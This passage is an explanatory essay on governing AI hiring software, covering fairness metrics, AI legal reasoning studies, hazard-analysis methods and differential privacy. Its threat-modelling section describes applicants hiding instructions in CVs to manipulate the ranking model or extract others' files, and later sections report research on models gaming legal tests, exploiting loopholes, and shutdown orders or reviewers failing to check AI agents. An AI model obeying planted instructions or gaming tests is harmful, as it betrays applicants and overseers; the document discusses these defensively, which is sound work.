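- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of shortlisted people who are suitable
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of suitable people whom the system leaves out
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of unsuitable people whom it shortlists

It seems fair to ask that the last three be the same for both sexes. A shortlisted woman would then be as likely to be suitable as a shortlisted man, and the system would make each kind of mistake equally often. But the four quantities are linked:

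FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in a study of software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. The relation follows from counting. Given the number of suitable people the system shortlists, PPV determines how many unsuitable people it also shortlists, and p determines how many unsuitable people there are in total. If p differs between the groups but the other two quantities on the right do not, FPR must differ too.

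The next table works this through for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with invented base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FNR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 20% |

An unsuitable man is four times as likely to be shortlisted as an unsuitable woman. The vendor could equalise the FPRs at 0.20 by shortlisting 160 unsuitable women instead of 40, but then only 50% of the shortlisted women would be suitable, compared with 80% of the shortlisted men. The impact ratio in the table is 0.40, so a system with equal PPV and FNR would fall far short of the 0.80 required by the four-fifths test. Better engineering would remove the conflict only if it produced a system that made no mistakes.

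Anyone choosing a measure should first ask where the base rates came from, because nobody observes suitability directly. If the employer counts people as suitable when they resemble staff it promoted in the past, and it promoted few women, the gap between 0.5 and 0.2 may reflect its own discrimination.

If the gap is real, somebody still has to choose a measure. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish two situations that engineers tend to confuse. In the first, there is a norm that the designers don't know yet but can learn. In the second, there is no agreed norm, and collecting more data will not produce one. Dobbe and colleagues argue that the second situation calls for deliberation with the people affected and a way for them to object later. In the hiring example, the employer should therefore record which measure it chose, who took part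 in the choice and which measures it gave up.

### When the measure misses the point

A system can also satisfy a well-defined measure that is the wrong one. A well-known case is a model that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It used cost as a measure of illness and so underrated Black patients' needs. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

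Shen, Tao and colleagues point out in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) that predictions of cost can be unbiased in such a case. An engineer who checked that the model predicted cost equally well for everyone would have passed it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they compared the scores with the patients' actual health.

If an employer's system ranks applicants by how long it expects them to stay, the employer could give a random sample of them a practical test, have someone mark it without seeing their names, and compare the marks with the ranks. If women do as well as men on the test but rank lower, the expected length of stay is a poor measure of ability.

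### What experts can check now

Shen and colleagues asked how far AI experts could vet a system against two checklists for governments that buy AI: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*. They sorted the work into what experts already know how to do, what needs new techniques and what needs other disciplines. Most of the checklists' demands involved all three. The table gives some of their results.

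| Demand | Experts can already | New techniques must | Other disciplines must help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound data | Measure imbalance between groups and find mislabelled records | Predict how a flaw in the data will affect decisions | What counts as proper consent, and whose view the labels reflect |
| Monitoring | Raise an alarm when a chosen measure crosses a threshold | Watch many measures without constant false alarms | How much change is acceptable |
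| Explaining a decision | Find the smallest change to the input that would alter the result | Define "smallest" for text and images | What a "meaningful explanation" is for the person concerned |
| The right goal | Split a task into parts and map the trade-offs between goals | Measure whether a technical goal matches the policy | What the policy's goal is |

Checking is fairly easy once somebody has chosen a measure and a threshold. In an afternoon, an engineer could set up a monthly alarm for an impact ratio below 0.80. Deciding whether the impact ratio is the right measure, or 0.80 the right threshold, belongs in the fourth column. Since Shen and colleagues wrote in 2023, better techniques may have shortened the list in the third column, but they can't do much to shorten the one in the fourth.

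The row on explanations matters to applicants who want to challenge a rejection. Software might report that a rejected applicant would have made the shortlist with two more years of experience. Shen and colleagues warn that such advice can be useless, because meeting the model's criteria may not satisfy the person who makes the final decision. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs what they call a justification, which gives reasons why the decision was right under the law, rather than an explanation, which identifies what the model used.

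### Letting a model read the law

Translating laws into rules that can be checked is laborious, and it might be unnecessary if an AI system could read and apply the law itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, should refuse to break the law even when their users order them to, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. Language models can work directly with the text of the law, whereas legal scholars who used to doubt such ideas assumed that programmers would have to turn each law into code.

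In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) add that the law has a stronger claim to legitimacy than the principles most models follow, because companies write most of those principles, whereas people in a democracy can influence the law through a public process. Courts also have long experience interpreting vague words. Kolt and colleagues regard the law as a minimum, because it does not cover many ethical questions and some laws are unjust.

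The vendor could use this approach by instructing the ranking model to obey employment law, or by having a second model review each shortlist for breaches. Both methods depend on how well models apply the law.

Language models apply the law very well on some questions. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger had been badly hurt in a car accident, and the judge had to choose between the law of Kansas, which capped part of the damages at $250,000, and that of Nebraska, which had no cap. In half of the versions, a rule required the judge to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, the judge had to apply a standard and find the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 always gave the answer that the experimenters had defined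 as correct, while the judges gave it 52% of the time.

Posner and Saran caution that the judges were not necessarily wrong in the remaining cases. A standard gives judges discretion, and some may have used it to reach a result they thought more just. The experiment needed an answer key, which allowed only one correct answer under the standard.

Patel and colleagues tested models on reasonableness without an answer key. They asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. The models' answers broadly followed the human ones but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour governments and corporations, and their answers were closer to the views of white, male, older and more educated people. Patel and colleagues call for more research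 to confirm these patterns. If these patterns hold, a model would be poorly suited to judging a company's treatment of women applicants.

A model can also know a law and still break it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing chatbots for a company, with a regulation included in their instructions. Under identical conditions, compliance rates differed by 46 percentage points between models. Some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the wording did not sound like a command. A line in the vendor's instructions about obeying employment law would therefore be weak evidence that the system obeys it.

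A second model that reviews the shortlists can itself be inconsistent. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that the verdicts models give when they apply a set of rules together are inconsistent with those they give when they apply each rule separately. A reviewing model might find no breach when it checks all three hiring norms together, then find one when asked about discrimination alone. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a model that, when asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping, gave a confident yes to some prompts and the opposite answer to others.

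### Who decides whether the model is right?

Better models may overcome these faults, but measuring their accuracy still requires somebody to know the right answers. That is easy for a speed limit, but for a standard, the measured accuracy depends on whom the examiner treats as the authority.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) illustrates the difficulty using essays from the Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners graded the same 15 answers, and on some contested points one examiner's reading differed from that of the other two. Of 26 models that graded the same answers, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's reading. Picking the model that agrees best with a panel of experts will therefore build the majority's view into the check. That may be acceptable for an exam, but in law a minority view sometimes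 prevails later.

Scoring a model's legal answers by whether they match the court's decision produces a different ranking from scoring them by the quality of their reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared the two methods on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in a small study with three human graders. The quality of a model's reasoning was essentially unrelated to whether it had predicted the court's decision. An examiner who wants both sound reasoning and correct outcomes therefore has to test for each separately.

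O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an AI agent follow its best prediction of what a court would decide. This ties the agent to a human authority and discourages eccentric readings of the law. But some legal questions never reach a court, and the prediction has to exclude improper influences, so that an agent doesn't conclude that an action is lawful because it could hide the evidence or bribe the judge. They also worry about letting a single judge change how every such agent behaves, and suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges should settle disputes about the law these agents follow.

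Developers may also train their models to do well on whatever legal tests exist. Kolt and colleagues warn that this could produce systems that exploit legal loopholes or break the law in ways the tests don't detect. They recommend adding tests in which skilled people look for such failures.

An employer that wants a model to review its shortlists could start by asking several employment lawyers to judge the same set of past cases independently. Where the lawyers agree, the employer can test the model against their answers. Where they disagree, the employer should send similar cases to a person, even when the model gives a confident answer.

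## Finding the ways the norm could be broken

Even after the employer has settled its requirements, including the first-name test and the ten-day deadline for answering challenges, it doesn't know how the system might break them. Safety, security and privacy engineers all have procedures for finding out before a system goes into use. Safety engineers look for parts that could fail and commands that could do damage, security engineers look for attackers, and privacy engineers look for personal data that could go where it shouldn't.

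### Scoring failures part by part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from the 1940s, and engineers have used it on the space shuttle and on nuclear power plants. A team divides a system into parts, or a process into steps, and lists the ways each could fail. For each failure, the team records the effect, the cause and how it could be detected. It then scores the failure from 1 to 10 on severity, how often it is likely to occur, and detection, where a high score means the failure would probably go unnoticed. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

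One step in the vendor's software might remove details that reveal an applicant's sex. An analyst can look for failures in such a step using the four headings that *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied to image-making software. The entries here are invented.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Does not work | The step stops running after an update | The model sees every first name |
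| Works only in part | It removes the name but leaves "captain of the women's football team" | The model can still infer the applicant's sex |
| Goes too far | It deletes the name of a women's college, and the degree with it | Some women seem to have no degree |
| Does something unintended | It deletes "maternity leave" and leaves a gap in the dates | The model marks the applicant down for the gap |

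The team might give the second failure 8 for severity, because women could lose jobs over it. It might give 4 for occurrence, and 7 for detection because the software would report no error. Multiplying these invented scores gives a risk priority number of 8 × 4 × 7 = 224.

Critics object to multiplying the scores because they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not twice as bad. A failure that scores 8 × 4 × 7 = 224 ranks just below one that scores 5 × 9 × 5 = 225. If the severity scale had one more level between 5 and 8, the first failure would score 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 and rank above the second, although neither failure had changed. Low scores can also outweigh a high one. A rare failure that ruins someone's career (10 × 2 × 3 = 60) ranks below a misspelt job title that appears every day and that nobody reports (2 × 9 × 8 = 144). In 2019 the American and German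 car industry associations replaced the multiplication in their joint handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight.

FMEA has a bigger gap in the hiring example, because the model may rank women lower even though no step has failed. This can happen if the vendor designed it to predict how long people will stay and it does so accurately. An analyst could list "predicts the wrong thing" as a failure, but only after somebody had begun to doubt that length of stay was the right thing to predict.

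### Following the commands

STPA, the method built on Leveson's control model, does not need a failed part. The analyst takes four steps.

1. Losses and hazards. The analyst asks what the people concerned stand to lose. Women could lose a fair chance of a job, and the hazard is a shortlist whose order depends on sex.
2. Control structure. The analyst draws who controls whom, from the regulator down to the language model.
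3. Unsafe control actions. The analyst checks each command for Leveson's four faults, such as carrying on too long. A complete entry names the controller, the action, the circumstances and the hazard. For example, the vendor keeps sending out shortlists after the AI developer has replaced the model, so their order may depend on sex.
4. Loss scenarios. The analyst asks why a controller would do that. The vendor may not know about the replacement because the developer gave no notice. Or it may know, but have promised the employer a shortlist by Friday.

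The first scenario leads to a requirement for a contract clause about notice, and the second to a rule that no shortlist goes out until the new model has passed the first-name test. An FMEA of the software would probably reveal neither scenario, since the software works. But an STPA analyst who draws only the organisations and their commands could easily overlook the women's football team. STPA also produces no scores, so the employer needs another way to decide what to fix first.

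An experiment at the University of Stuttgart compared the two methods with fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In the experiment, reported in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students in three groups analysed the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different method for each system.

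| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

Per minute of work, STPA did only slightly better than FMEA. The percentages are shares of the requirements found with any of the three methods, so they leave out requirements that every group missed. Only five of the students had a background in safety analysis, and none of the three systems learned from data.

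### Looking for attackers

In threat modelling, security engineers draw how data moves through a system and mark the trust boundaries, where data arrives from somebody they do not control. At each boundary they ask what an attacker could do. Many use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist whose letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have).

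In the ranking system, every CV crosses a trust boundary. The language model receives both the vendor's instructions and the applicant's CV as text, and cannot reliably identify which text has authority over it. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV may gain some of the vendor's power over the ranking. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV near the top of the list, and whoever would have been twentieth loses a place. There is also a privacy risk if the model can read other applicants' files while it scores a CV, because a hidden instruction might make it disclose them. This is a reason to give the model one CV at a time.

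If the vendor responded by rejecting any CV that contains invisible text, it would also reject honest applicants whose CV templates include some, and they wouldn't know why. Threat modelling is also a poor way to find unintended discrimination, because it starts from an attacker.

### Following the data

Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven developed LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE. Analysts again draw the flow of data, but they look for seven kinds of threat to the people the data describes. The hiring examples are invented.

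| Threat | Example in the ranking system |
|---|---|
| Linking | The vendor connects one person's applications to several employers |
| Identifying | Someone works out who wrote a CV after the vendor has removed the name |
| Non-repudiation | An applicant cannot plausibly deny having once mentioned an illness |
| Detecting | A current boss learns from an error message that an employee has applied |
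| Data disclosure | The vendor collects or shares more than the ranking needs |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Applicants do not know that software ranked them, or cannot correct their data |
| Non-compliance | The employer keeps CVs longer than the law allows |

The third row shows how security and privacy can conflict. A security engineer wants reliable records so that nobody can deny what they did, while a privacy engineer may see the same records as a threat. Applicants need some of those records to exercise their right to challenge a rejection, so the employer has to decide which ones to keep and for how long.

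European data protection law requires an organisation to carry out a broader assessment, called a data protection impact assessment, before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The organisation describes the processing and its purpose, considers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and sets out measures to address them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority. The other methods do not cover whether the processing is necessary. An employer that considered this might find that most of its vacancies attract only 60 applications (an invented figure), few enough for a recruiter to read.

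The European Union's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for some high-risk systems. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if harm occurs, including how to complain. For hiring software, the duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. Other private employers would not have to write an assessment, although their applicants face the same risks.

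### Trials on AI systems

None of these methods was designed for systems that learn. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who worked on managing the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They asked how participants managed these risks, what got in their way, and whether FMEA or STPA might help. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes and invited participants to try it on a system they had assessed before.

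Most welcomed the structure, since they had no agreed definition of social and ethical risk and no standard way to assess it. They thought FMEA paid too little attention to how people use a system. STPA starts from people and what they could lose, but some worried that it reduces social life to commands and feedback. One researcher said it was very hard to get colleagues to write down a model of the entire system, which STPA depends on. Another could not tell whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely, so an occurrence score would be a guess. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering.

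In their 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues tried both methods on text-to-image models at three stages: training data preparation, product assembly and use by a film-maker. At these stages, they found 22, 14 and 11 possible failures with FMEA, and 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions with STPA. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

With both methods, the analysts found that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, whose artists might then find the product less useful. Only with STPA did they find failures between teams, such as the responsible AI team sending its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The analysts did all this without knowing how the image model worked inside, which suggests that an employer or a vendor that rents a model could use these methods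 too. They could compare their lists with published research but had no way to count what both methods had missed.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, software that sets insulin doses, and image generation for storyboards. The steps of STPA still worked, but an AI system's place in the control structure could change. The infection warning is advice as long as doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls them. Similarly, if an employer told its recruiters to interview only people on the shortlist, the software would in effect control the recruiters, and the control diagram would have to be redrawn even though the software was unchanged.

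In *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022), Edgar Jatho, Joshua Kroll and colleagues applied STPA to the widely used databases in which US states track prescriptions for drugs such as opioids. Several of these databases give each patient a risk score based on machine learning. The researchers used STPA both to find social and ethical risks and to derive specific design changes.

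More recently, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied the most advanced AI in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, using the example of a generic AI company whose own engineers use AI agents to write code. They did not use FMEA because it lists the failures of individual components and is less suited to problems that arise from interactions between them. Using STPA, they found that an order to shut down an agent could come too late if the warning reached the overseers slowly or the company's decision procedure took too long. With a related method that looks for gaps in a written plan, they found that companies' public documents name someone with the authority to widen an AI system's deployment but nobody with the authority to narrow it.

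They used a third method to examine how safeguards could weaken even when nobody makes a mistake. In one pattern, a human reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and ends up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code independently. A recruiter who reads the software's reasons for a ranking before opening the CV could fall into the same habit. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so their findings identify places where a company could look for these faults but don't establish that any company has them.

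### How much depends on the analyst

In all of these trials, the analysts had to decide where the system ended and what counted as a loss, and other analysts might have decided differently. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026), a study of recruitment, gives some idea of how much this matters. The researchers adapted an older safety method to look for unfairness. They tried it first on a constructed example much like the ranking system, then on hiring at a manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a school of a Swiss university with about 150. In both organisations, people chose the candidates, and AI helped to write material such as job advertisements.

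Two analysts marked hazards on the same diagrams separately and then compared notes.

| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both analysts | 7 | 6 |
| Found only by one | 2 | 3 |
| Found only by the other | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

They had independently found only 13 of the 29 hazards. An organisation that relied on one of them would have missed between two and six.

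The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice, and the same formula works here:

estimated total = (found by first analyst × found by second) / found by both

The estimate is 9 × 13 / 7 for the manufacturer and 9 × 11 / 6 for the school, or about 17 hazards each. The formula assumes that the analysts worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to spot. The two analysts used the same method and diagrams, so they probably missed some of the same hazards, and the true totals are likely to be higher. The school's staff mentioned informal arrangements that the diagram left out.

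A second analyst is therefore worthwhile. Some teams use a language model to suggest hazards. Carlucci and colleagues used one for their loss scenarios, but they checked its output and treated it only as a set of candidates. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies new hazards in them. For example, someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool could release a report with unresolved errors.

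### From a list of hazards to a different design

A good list of hazards is of little use to applicants if nothing changes. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), by the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, examines this problem by comparing two US government departments that planned to use radio chips to identify travellers. The same statute required both to write privacy impact assessments. The State Department's was cursory, while the Department of Homeland Security looked at the matter much more thoroughly. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference largely to people and organisation, including Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expertise and some independence. Two departments are too few to confirm this explanation, but they show that the same legal duty can produce very different work.

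The people Rismani and colleagues interviewed described similar obstacles inside AI companies. Ethics reviews were sometimes optional. Reviewers were often outside the product team and had no power to act on their findings. Some remedies would have taken months or years, and product teams had reason to delay them because they were rewarded for launching.

An organisation may accept a hazard but refuse the remedy. At the manufacturer, Broccia and colleagues warned that a CV's layout could influence how reviewers judged it, and suggested a standard application form. The director who dealt with them called the hazard "super realistic" but rejected the form as too impersonal for the company. At the university school, staff said they already had many of the suggested safeguards, and rejected one hazard because somebody was already responsible for the process. The study ended with these discussions,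 so it shows that staff found most of the remedies sensible, but not whether hiring became fairer. An employer could make its own assessment easier to check by recording, for each hazard, what it changed, who decided, and the reason if it changed nothing.

### Many uses, many people, different ideas of harm

The practitioners interviewed in 2022 doubted that FMEA or STPA would work for a general-purpose model, which has either no defined application or very many. One response is to narrow the use enough to analyse it. For the image software, Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague, so they analysed how a particular storyboard was made and published, where people could control the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. The vendor could likewise limit its product to ranking applicants for office jobs in one country, and analyse that use. The limit must hold in practice,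 because the analysis won't cover everything the system does if recruiters can also ask it which current employees seem likely to resign.

AI can also spread a small harm over many people. Suppose the ranking places each woman only a few positions lower. The severity looks low to someone scoring a single application, but across 10,000 applications a year the effect could determine who works for the company. If many employers buy the same product, the same people may be ranked lower by all of them. Broccia and colleagues account for this by including breadth in their scale of impact, where minor unfairness to a few people is "low" and structural unfairness is "critical". They have not yet tested whether different analysts would give the same ratings.

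People may also disagree about whether something is a harm. Everyone agrees that an aircraft crash is one, but they may not agree about rejecting an applicant for being introverted. The manufacturer's director argued that if a job requires an extrovert, an introvert is not qualified. An introverted applicant might ask whether the job really requires one. No applicants took part in the case studies at either organisation, so the people who ran the hiring decided which hazards were realistic.

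The usual answer is to involve the people affected. European data protection law asks organisations to seek their views "where appropriate", which gives the employer plenty of discretion not to ask. Involving them also costs money. A product manager told Rismani and colleagues that the people with the right knowledge are rarely on the team, and that finding them and explaining the project takes time. An employer could start by asking a few rejected applicants and a trade union what they would add to the list of losses, before the analysts draw any diagrams.

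Some parents might want the software to ignore career breaks, while others might want credit for what they did during the breaks. Rismani and colleagues point out that when the analysis begins with a written list of losses, anyone can see what the analysts left out and object. The employer should therefore put both views on the list, even if it can satisfy only one.

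## Building the rule in and proving that it holds

The employer can rule out some of the hazards on its list in advance. If the ranking software never passes photographs to the language model, nobody has to test whether photographs affect the ranking. A guarantee like this also covers CVs that nobody thought to test, as long as its assumptions hold. But it covers only one precisely stated property, which may be narrower than the legal or ethical norm it is meant to satisfy.

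### Differential privacy

Suppose the vendor trains a model on last year's CVs and sells it to other employers. An outsider might work out from the model's responses that a particular person had applied, which could get that person into trouble with their current boss. Removing names gives little protection, because the rest of a CV often identifies its author.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what such an outsider can learn. It is a property of the process that turns data into a release, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. Any given result must be about as likely without one person's data as with it. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, give the condition in this form:

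Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here M is the process, D and D′ are two data sets that differ only in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. The condition must hold for every such pair, in either order. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The parameter δ (delta) is the small probability that this limit may fail.

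With δ at zero and ε = 1, a result can be at most 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. The table shows what an attacker could then come to believe about whether someone's CV was in the data. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the beliefs for ε = 1. The other rows follow from the same rule, that the odds can grow by at most a factor of e^ε.

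| ε | Factor e^ε | A belief of 1% can rise to | A belief of 50% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99% |

The ε values of releases from the same data add up. If the vendor publishes ten reports about the same CVs, each at ε = 0.5, it can promise only ε = 5 for all ten together. The permitted factor rises from 1.6 to 148, although each report looks safe by itself. Engineers therefore set a limit on the total ε, called the privacy budget, and stop publishing when they reach it.

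Engineers usually meet the condition by adding random noise. If the employer publishes the number of women it shortlisted for each post, one person can change that count by at most one, so the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the published count is off by more than one person about 37% of the time. That hardly matters for a count of 176. But when only a handful of people apply, one more woman on the shortlist can greatly change the impact ratio, so noise of that size could hide discrimination or suggest it where there is none. Small groups are hard both to protect and to audit because each member makes a visible difference. The employer could publish the noisy counts and give an auditor the exact ones in confidence.

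### What else has to hold

A vendor could advertise ε = 1 and still protect applicants badly. NIST depicts the conditions for protection as a pyramid, with ε at the top, factors such as security in the middle and the way the organisation collected the data at the bottom. Each level depends on those below it. Near and Darais (2023) warned in the draft of NIST's guidelines on differential privacy that a breach of the raw data cancels the guarantee completely, so the noise in the vendor's model would no longer protect applicants if someone copied its CV database.

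NIST published the final version as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). According to Brännvall and colleagues, it gives only loose starting points for ε. It reports that 0.1 generally provides strong protection and that values below 1 are considered reasonable. Many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20, but those near the top of that range do not always provide meaningful protection. Several experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) preferred an ε of 4 or less, while one thought up to 20 might be acceptable for complex data. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value for ε.

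Another question in the guidelines is what exactly the guarantee protects, which they call the unit of privacy. If the vendor protects each CV at ε = 0.5, an applicant who has sent six CVs has a combined ε of 3 (invented figures). *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports the same weakness in its method, which protects each prompt rather than each person.

Even an honestly reported ε can mislead. The US Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for the 2020 data that states use to draw electoral districts. Taken literally, that lets one person's data change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 300 million, which is almost no protection. Terada and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the Bureau reported its guarantee. The Bureau had used another variant of differential privacy and converted the guarantee into ε and δ, which lost a lot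 of precision. They calculated that the protection against an attacker who accepts a 1% rate of false alarms was equivalent to ε = 4.25. Such an attacker could still recognise up to about 70% of true cases. A buyer who compares two products by ε alone could therefore pick the weaker one.

### A language model with a privacy guarantee

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. The model is small, with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). During training, the developers limited how much any one example could change the model and added noise to each update. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with a δ of about one in nine billion.

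The privacy guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A short CV would fit into one sequence, but a person's writing across the web would fill many. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a document with seven copies, the protection weakens to ε = 14 at best, and δ also grows.

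The developers looked for memorised text by giving the model the beginnings of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued them as in the original. They detected none, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. The next table shows the loss in quality as scores on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2, from 2019 |
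|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's own comparison puts the model about five years behind models trained without such protection.

Models trained with differential privacy also make more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) further trained an older model on Wikipedia articles newer than its original data, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training, compared with 33.8% with differential privacy at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. On these topics, the drop at ε = 16 was small enough to be due to chance, but human raters also found more unsupported claims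 in that model's articles. VaultGemma likewise did worse than the ordinary Gemma models.

Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact has to recur several times before a model trained this way learns it. This follows from the method's purpose, which is to limit the influence of any single record. In the hiring example, the model could learn what a common degree is worth but misjudge a rare foreign qualification. If most people with that qualification belong to one ethnic group, protecting privacy has made discrimination more likely.

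The vendor rents its model, so it could apply differential privacy only when it trains the model further on CVs. VaultGemma's developers warn that this approach leaves the original training data unprotected and that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

### Why a small ε does not settle privacy

Suppose the vendor uses rejected applicants' CVs to train a marketing model with differential privacy at ε = 0.1. The guarantee is strong enough that nobody could reliably tell from the model whether a given person had applied, but the vendor has still broken the rule on data use. Conversely, a recruiter who reads a full CV without added noise follows the rule, because the applicant wanted the recruiter to read it.

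The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) summarises it as the view that privacy is the appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, which cover who sends the information, who receives it, what it is about and on what terms it is shared. A doctor may properly send an applicant's health record to a specialist, but not to the employer.

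*PIMENTO* (2026), a proposal for software that answers questions about private text, combines contextual integrity, which determines whether a flow of information is appropriate, with differential privacy, which limits how much the flow reveals about individuals. The employer needs to know whether a flow is appropriate before it is worth asking how much it reveals.

Differential privacy also permits conclusions about people in general. If the CVs show that people with career breaks tend to leave sooner, the model can learn this and mark down a woman whose own CV was never in the data. The privacy guarantee still holds, because her data had no effect on the model, but it was not designed to prevent discrimination.

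A general-purpose model makes the setting harder to identify, because the same software may receive a CV, a medical question and a love letter within an hour. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type into language models in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*. More than three-quarters of the papers offered one method for every use, as did all 11 publicly available tools they examined. They recommend building and testing protection for particular applications. The vendor can do this more easily because it knows its software handles job applications. A filter that removes every mention of illness might suit the ranking step, but it would block an applicant's request for a wheelchair-accessible interview room.

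### Checking the flow of data against policy

If a norm specifies which information flows are appropriate, software can check whether a system's flows comply. The *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) describes research on writing such norms in logic so that a computer can look for violations.

Microsoft did this on a large scale for its search engine, Bing. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Sen, Guha and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that checked Bing's data processing every day. Before the system was introduced, lawyers wrote the privacy policy, specialists in each product group interpreted it, developers changed their programs, and auditors later asked whether the changes were still in place. A single step could take weeks of meetings.

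The system had two parts. Legalease was a simple language in which lawyers and privacy staff could write a policy as rules that allow or deny a use of data, with exceptions. One clause in the researchers' example promised not to use full IP addresses, which identify a device on the internet, for advertising. In Legalease this became a rule that denied the use of IP addresses for advertising, with an exception for shortened addresses. The employer's rule on applicants' data could look like this:

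DENY DataType CV
EXCEPT ALLOW DataType CV UseForPurpose Hiring

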